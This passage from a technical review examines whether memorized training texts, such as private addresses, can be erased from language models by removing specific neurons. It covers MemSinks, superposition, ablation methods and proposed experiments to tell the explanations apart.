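Gradient masking needs a list of the repeated texts before training starts, but MemSinks doesn't, because every text gets an ID and a text that appears once uses its sinks once. All copies of a text must have the same ID, however. In the larger experiments, Ghosal and colleagues computed each ID by hashing the document's tokens, which gives identical documents the same ID. A copy with one extra space or a different headline would almost certainly get a different ID.

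To test how much this matters, they randomly changed the IDs of some repeated texts during training. The method still worked with 10% of the IDs changed, but it isolated memorization much less well with 50% changed. The IDs of natural duplicates could easily be that inconsistent, given how many near-copies Chang and colleagues found in a deduplicated corpus.

A private address is an especially hard case because it may recur in different documents. If it appears on ten different web pages, each page gets its own ID and its own set of sink neurons. With 30% of the sinks on for each page, the chance that a particular sink is on for all ten is $0.3^{10}$, or about six in a million. Only the shared neurons are certain to be on every time, so the model would probably memorize the address there, and removing the sinks would not erase it.

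Assigning IDs to smaller pieces of text might help. The larger experiments attach an ID to every token so that one training sequence can contain several documents. A developer could use these per-token IDs to give an address its own ID wherever it appears. But the developer would have to find the addresses before training, and could then delete them from the data instead.

### Removing one text alone

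Maini et al. and Ghosal et al. both remove all the memorization neurons together. This suits a developer who wants a model that reproduces as little memorized text as possible. It doesn't meet the standard for deleting a single item, because it also removes the neurons for every other memorized text. Neither paper tests removing only one item's neurons.

Removing one story's sinks would probably affect other stories too. In the 344-million-parameter model, two stories share an average of about 110 of their 370 sinks in each layer, so every other story would lose about 30% of its sinks on average. Whether the model could still recall them depends on how redundant their sinks are, which an experiment could measure with the DEL benchmark's control items.

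Reserving separate sinks for each item would avoid the overlap. With 1,230 sinks per layer, each of the 100 repeated stories could have 12. But the developer would have to know before training which items might need removing, and a list of 5,000 documents would outnumber the sinks in each layer. Twelve neurons per layer might also be too few to hold a story, in which case the shared neurons would store more of it.

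The model would also need a way to select which sinks to switch on when someone uses it, because a user's prompt doesn't come with an ID as each training text does. To keep 99 memorized stories and delete one, the developer would have to either leave the other 99 stories' sinks on for every prompt, which never happens in training, or find a way to match each prompt to a story. Ghosal and colleagues avoid this problem by always removing the sinks before they test the model.

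Even with separate sinks, part of the recall might stay in the shared neurons. *Position* (2026), which argues for more research on how models change during training, highlights experiments by Huang and colleagues (2024) in which more than half of the interventions that made a model produce memorized tokens relied only on components for general language modelling. If some recall does stay in the shared neurons, assigning neurons in advance can isolate some of what distinguishes one text from another, but the model could still reconstruct the more predictable parts.

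Neither group has tested whether someone could recover the removed items. Ghosal and colleagues list extraction attacks as future work, and Maini and colleagues measured only how the edited network labels its original training images. A relearning attack would also test this by checking whether the edited model relearned the items much faster than a model that had never seen them learned them. If it did, the shared neurons would still contain part of what the deletion was supposed to remove.

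## Why removing one item's neurons harms other items

Ordinary training does not reserve neurons for particular examples, and switching off the neurons that a method finds for one item usually impairs the model's recall of other items too. This has at least four possible explanations. The search may be imprecise and pick unrelated neurons along with the right ones. Related items may share neurons. Each neuron may serve many unrelated items. The model may also produce the memorized text mostly with its general language ability. All four can be partly true of the same model, but a better search would solve the problem only if the item has neurons of its own.

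### An imprecise search

If each memorized item has its own neurons, the damage to other items should shrink as search methods improve. There is plenty of room for improvement, since even the best methods in the INJ benchmark selected many wrong neurons. Better objectives also help. BalancedSubnet did much less damage than Subnet, although the two erased memorized items about equally well. Maini and colleagues concluded that a small set of neurons often determines whether a classifier recalls a wrong label, but the sets could be small because the predictions are fragile.

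*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* offers weak support for private storage of rare texts. At each checkpoint, the researchers compared the gradient for one text with the weight changes caused by a batch of other training data. For memorized texts with at most five copies, the cosine similarity stayed near zero for most of training, so learning other texts neither strengthened nor weakened recall on average. But texts the model had not memorized also scored near zero, and in a model with a billion weights, two unrelated directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. Averaging over a whole batch can also hide a conflict with a few related texts.

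Looking for highly selective neurons may not be a good way to find private ones. UnitMem has the same form as an older score that measures how strongly a neuron favours one class of images. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found that channels in CIFAR-10 networks with higher values of that older score tended to matter less when removed, with a correlation of −0.43 between the score and a channel's importance.

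Imprecision is probably only part of the explanation. Ghosal and colleagues used the same search on random strings and natural stories, and it worked much better on the random strings, so natural text is probably harder to separate from the rest of the model.

### Neurons shared by related items

If related items share neurons, removing the neurons for one memorized address should harm recall of other addresses more than recall of poems. Chang and colleagues saw roughly this pattern in GPT2-XL.

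However, an imprecise search could produce the same pattern. Suppose that recalling one address requires neurons 1, 2 and 3, and recalling another requires neurons 1, 2 and 4. The shared neurons might handle the format of an address, while neurons 3 and 4 might supply the house numbers. A search that looks only at the first address will select neurons 1, 2 and 3, and removing them will prevent the model from recalling either address. Removing only neuron 3 would prevent it from recalling the first address without affecting the second.

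Separation is impossible only if the two addresses have no such private neurons. For instance, both might use neurons 1 and 2 and differ only in how active each neuron is. Unrelated items can also share neurons this way.

### More items than neurons

Superposition means a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is anything the network represents separately, such as a topic, a grammatical property or a memorized passage. Each feature has a direction, a particular combination of activations across many neurons, instead of its own neuron. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) introduced small networks for studying this.

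Consider two neurons that hold three memorized items. The activations for the items are

$$a=(0.71,\,0.71),\qquad b=(-0.97,\,0.26),\qquad c=(0.26,\,-0.97),$$

which point 120 degrees apart. The network scores each item by multiplying the current activations by that item's direction and adding the results. It recites the item if the score is above 0.4. When item A is present, A scores 1 and the other two score −0.5, so the network recites only A. The same is true of B and C.

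One could delete A by zeroing a neuron or by subtracting the activations' component along $a$, which gives $h'=h-(a\cdot h)\,a$. The table shows each item's score when only that item is present.

| Edit | Item A | Item B | Item C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Zero neuron 1 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| Zero neuron 2 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| Zero both neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove direction $a$ | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

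Zeroing either neuron leaves A in place and erases one of the other items, and zeroing both erases everything, so no choice of neurons deletes A alone. Removing A's direction does delete only A, though it lowers the scores of B and C from 1 to 0.75 because their directions overlap with A's. If the same two neurons held more items, removing A's direction could erase some of them too.

A neuron can also contribute to several features without superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, points out that the features' directions may be perpendicular to each other but not aligned with individual neurons. If two neurons hold only two items, at (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), zeroing either neuron halves both items' scores, from 1 to 0.5. Removing one item's direction instead leaves the other's score at 1. Neurons are the wrong unit to delete whether or not there is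 superposition, but deleting an item's direction harms the other items only when there is.

*Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter et al., 2023) argues that a separate neuron for each memorized text would be very inefficient. A model recites only one text at a time, so different texts can share neurons with little interference. The researchers trained toy networks to compress inputs with 10,000 features into two hidden neurons and then reconstruct them. With few training examples, the networks memorized the examples and spaced the examples' activations evenly, like the corners of a regular polygon. With many examples, they learned general features instead, five of which formed a pentagon.

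In a comment published with the paper, Adam Jermyn reported that when one example appeared five times in a training set of 30,000, the network memorized it in place of one of the five general features. The two neurons then held the memorized example and four general features, so zeroing either neuron would affect the general features as well as the memorized example.

These networks are tiny, and Henighan and colleagues call their account naive, but there is some indirect evidence from larger networks. Morcos and colleagues found that networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy faster than networks trained on true labels as more randomly chosen neurons or channels were switched off. The networks trained on shuffled labels were also more sensitive to noise added to all neurons. This suggests that memorization takes up a large part of a network's capacity, but it doesn't show how individual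 items overlap.

If superposition were the main cause, removing one item's neurons should harm unrelated items about as much as related ones, unless the network gives related items similar directions. In GPT2-XL, removal harmed related texts the most. The overlap in the weights selected for different memorized images could equally come from superposition or from a shared trigger.

### Reciting with general language ability

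A model that recites an address also relies on general patterns, such as "NY" tending to follow "New York". If recall depends mostly on such patterns, only a small part of it would be specific to the item, and many of the neurons it requires would be ones the model also uses for ordinary text.

Huang and colleagues tested this with passages they had planted in a 160-million-parameter Pythia model. In one experiment, the model recited a passage from its opening while they interfered with that opening. They replaced the running vector of one prompt token at one layer with a vector from random text, and checked whether the model still produced the next memorized token. Let $p_l$ be the share of swaps at location $l$ after which it did. The token's dependence on the opening is then

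$$d_t=1-\min_l p_l .$$

The paper prints a maximum instead of a minimum, but it also says the first recited token should have a score of 1, which only the minimum gives.

Some memorized tokens did not depend on the start of the passage. For example, a closing parenthesis depended on the opening parenthesis, and a direct object depended on its verb. The share of tokens that depended on the start of the passage fell as the recitation continued. No single vector in the prompt encoded the whole passage.

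A token that doesn't depend on the opening may not come from general ability. The twentieth token might depend on the ten memorized tokens before it, and that dependence would be just as specific to the passage. Replacing one vector at a time could also miss information that two prompt tokens both carry.

Huang and colleagues' comparison with the control model, which never saw the passages, avoids the first problem. The control correctly predicted about 25% of the memorized tokens unaided. For the rest, Huang and colleagues copied internal values from the trained model into the control and checked whether the control then produced the memorized token. For each feed-forward or attention layer, they measured how often this worked when they copied the layer's output ($p_{\text{out}}$), when they copied only its input and let the control's own weights do the computation ($p_{\text{in}}$), and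 when they copied neither ($p_{\text{none}}$). The share of the layer's effect that the control's weights can reproduce is

$$R=\frac{p_{\text{in}}-p_{\text{none}}}{p_{\text{out}}-p_{\text{none}}}.$$

If the three success rates were 50%, 35% and 10%, $R$ would be 25/40, or about 63%. $R$ was above 50% in most layers but fell to about 30% in a few lower layers, which probably hold more of what the model learned from the passages. Copying values at a single layer could produce one or two memorized tokens, but almost never four in a row.

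These results suggest that much of the model's ability to recite the passage comes from weights learned without it. But both models started from the same checkpoint and trained separately only briefly, so their weights were bound to be similar. A text learned early in pretraining could shape the model's general features instead of relying on existing ones.

The results imply that a search for neurons to remove shouldn't try to make every token of the target less likely. Trying to make "NY" less likely may select neurons that help the model place New York in the right state. A better objective would count only the tokens that a control model gets wrong, such as the house number.

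Huang and colleagues also ran Chang and colleagues' neuron-removal code on GPT-Neo-125M. Removing 0.1% of the neurons lowered accuracy by 24.8 percentage points on the target texts and by 9.4 points on other memorized texts. With the original prompts, the longest match to the memorized ending averaged 4 tokens out of 50. When they moved the start or end of the prompt and took the best of many attempts, the longest match averaged 14 tokens. The model often repeated itself on the altered prompts. The deletion had therefore damaged the model's general ability but left some of the text recoverable.

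Ghosal and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect this kind of mixing. They prove that, in a simplified linear network, gradient descent does not converge to a solution that stores a memorized example entirely in separate features. Training tends towards solutions with small weights, which reuse the general features. The proof rules out complete separation, but the overlap could still be small. Their gradient-masked model also predicts poorly, which suggests that forcing strict separation harms performance.

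### Memorized exceptions to a rule

In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) traced this mixing to single neurons. They trained small transformers on two reasoning tasks and, in the main experiments, gave 5% of the training examples wrong answers. In one task, the model adds two four-digit numbers. Every digit of a wrong answer differs from the corresponding digit of the true sum, so correct addition can't produce any part of it. In the other task, the model answers questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" It learns each relationship from a separate sentence, so to answer a question like this for the first time, it must first identify the mentor.

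By the end of training, the models reproduced nearly all the wrong answers in their training data and still solved new problems almost perfectly. The addition model learned the rule first. By step 4,000, it gave the correct first digit for almost all the sums whose training answers were wrong, even though it had never seen their true answers. It began to memorize the wrong answers only after step 5,000.

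Even then, the model computed the true answer before giving the memorized one. Du and colleagues converted the running vector at each layer into a predicted digit. Just before the last layer, this gave the true digit for about 50% of the memorized sums and the memorized digit for about 10%. After the last layer, it gave the true digit for about 0% and the memorized digit for about 100%. They saw the same two stages in a larger model with half a billion parameters.

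Memorized answers also relied on the intermediate steps of reasoning, such as working out who Adam's mentor is, even though a model could in principle memorize an answer without them. When Du and colleagues removed the readable trace of the mentor from the model's activations, its memorized answers became substantially less likely. The drop was larger for answers to new questions. Disabling the attention heads that carried the names and relationships had a similar effect, which suggests that the memorized answers drew on many parts of the input without depending entirely on any one. The connections that mattered for solving new problems were often a subset of those that mattered for memorized answers.

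To find the neurons involved in addition, Du and colleagues compared the final model with a checkpoint from step 1,000, before it had memorized the wrong answers. For each memorized sum, they replaced one feed-forward neuron's activation in the final model with its value from the checkpoint and measured how much this weakened the memorized answer.

One training example gave 6108 as the answer to 3536 + 4028, instead of 7564. At the checkpoint, the most influential neuron for this example was strongly active for sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. It kept largely the same pattern in the final model, but its activation for this example fell from 2.07 to 0.18, which helped the model give the wrong answer. Du and colleagues call such small exceptions to a general pattern "outlier heuristics".

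They also replaced the activations of a whole feed-forward layer at once. In the higher layers, this sharply weakened the memorized answers but had little effect on ordinary sums, and accuracy on new sums returned to 100%. The lower layers mattered less, since even activations from an unrelated sum caused only mild damage there.

The method itself partly produces this result, because the checkpoint's higher layers already represent the true answer and copying them should restore it. New weights in earlier layers can also change a neuron's activation. The example neuron is better evidence for shared neurons, because its activation kept its general pattern but changed sharply for one memorized sum.

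Switching off that neuron would be the wrong way to delete the memorized answer. It would lower the activation for 3536 + 4028 only from 0.18 to 0, but it would remove a strong and useful signal for many ordinary sums between 7,000 and 9,000. The copying experiment worked because it restored the old activation for each sum separately, whereas deletion sets one value for all inputs. Unlike the memorized answer, a private address doesn't contradict a rule, so a model may memorize it by making neurons more active instead of less.

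### Damage from setting neurons to zero

Some of the measured damage may come from the way experimenters switch neurons off. If a neuron's activation is never close to zero in normal use, setting it to zero puts the network in a state that did not occur in training. Later layers may then behave unpredictably even if the neuron carried no useful information.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes deletion, which removes information about the input, from spoofing, which inserts misleading information. To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson replace a component's output with the constant that does the least damage. They tested this on GPT-2 small with sentences that require the model to work out which of two people received something. For the median component, the best constant caused 11.1% as much damage as zero and 33.0% as much as the component's average output.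 Zero and the best constant both carry no information about the input, so the other 89% of the damage from zeroing was due to spoofing. But these components were whole attention heads and feed-forward layers, and zeroing one neuron is a much smaller change.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 for ordinary text and 5 for the target. Zeroing it removes 3 from ordinary text and 5 from the target. Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average, about 3, so it removes only the extra 2 from the target. Halving the activation removes 1.5 from ordinary text and 2.5 from the target, which is gentler than zeroing but no more specific. If the neuron is normally inactive, its average is close to zero and mean ablation does almost the same as zeroing.

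According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), mean ablation has the advantage of removing information that varies between inputs while keeping what is constant, such as basic grammar processing. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that researchers had to keep more components to preserve a model's performance when they set the rest to zero than when they replaced it with averages.

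Replacing a neuron's activation with its average isn't always better than setting it to zero. Morcos and colleagues found that the average did more damage in their image classifiers. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) could not reproduce this in general, and found that the better choice depended on the activation function, the training method and the order in which neurons were removed. Zero was better in networks trained with dropout, probably because they had already learned to work with neurons missing.

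Few studies compare ablation methods on memorized items. Hintersdorf and colleagues used NeMo to find neurons, then multiplied their activations by different factors. Positive factors did not fully stop Stable Diffusion from copying, and negative factors worked no better than zero. Kasliwal and colleagues, by contrast, found that halving weights worked better than zeroing them in another kind of image generator. Neither result shows how mean ablation would compare.

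Removing random neurons did almost no damage in the DEL benchmark, so zeroing isn't harmful in itself. But the neurons the methods select probably have larger activations than random ones, so zeroing them changes the network more. A fairer control would use random neurons with similar activations. Experimenters could also repeat the deletions, setting the neurons to the constants that do the least damage to ordinary text instead of to zero. If the target item stayed erased and the control items recovered, zeroing would have caused the extra damage. This edit would be practical, because setting a neuron to a constant is the same as removing it and adjusting the next layer's bias (a fixed number added to each output).

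### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Each experiment below compares two explanations. Several need planted items or a control model like Huang and colleagues'.

| Explanations | Experiment | How to interpret the result |
|---|---|---|
| Imprecise search or neurons shared by related items | Plant two addresses in separate neurons and delete one. Repeat with two naturally memorized addresses. | Equal damage to the other address suggests an imprecise search. More damage between the natural addresses suggests shared neurons. |
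| Imprecise search or superposition | Learn the best set of neurons and the best direction to remove, using the same control texts for both. | If removing neurons does as little damage, the item has private neurons. If removing a direction does much less, superposition or rotation is more likely. |
| Imprecise search or general ability | Plant random strings and natural passages with equal repetition, and delete each to the same degree. | Similar damage suggests an imprecise search. More damage from deleting natural passages suggests general ability. |
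| Neurons shared by related items or superposition | Delete one text and test related and unrelated texts that the model recalled equally well. | Damage mainly to related texts suggests that they share neurons. Damage to both suggests superposition. |
| Neurons shared by related items or general ability | Delete one address and test other memorized addresses and addresses the model has never seen. | Damage only to the memorized addresses suggests shared memories. Worse predictions for both suggest general ability. |
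| Superposition or general ability | During recitation, give the located neurons the activations they have in a control model reading the same text. Compare this with zeroing them. | If both stop recall, the neurons carry something specific to the item. If only zeroing does, they mostly do general work. |
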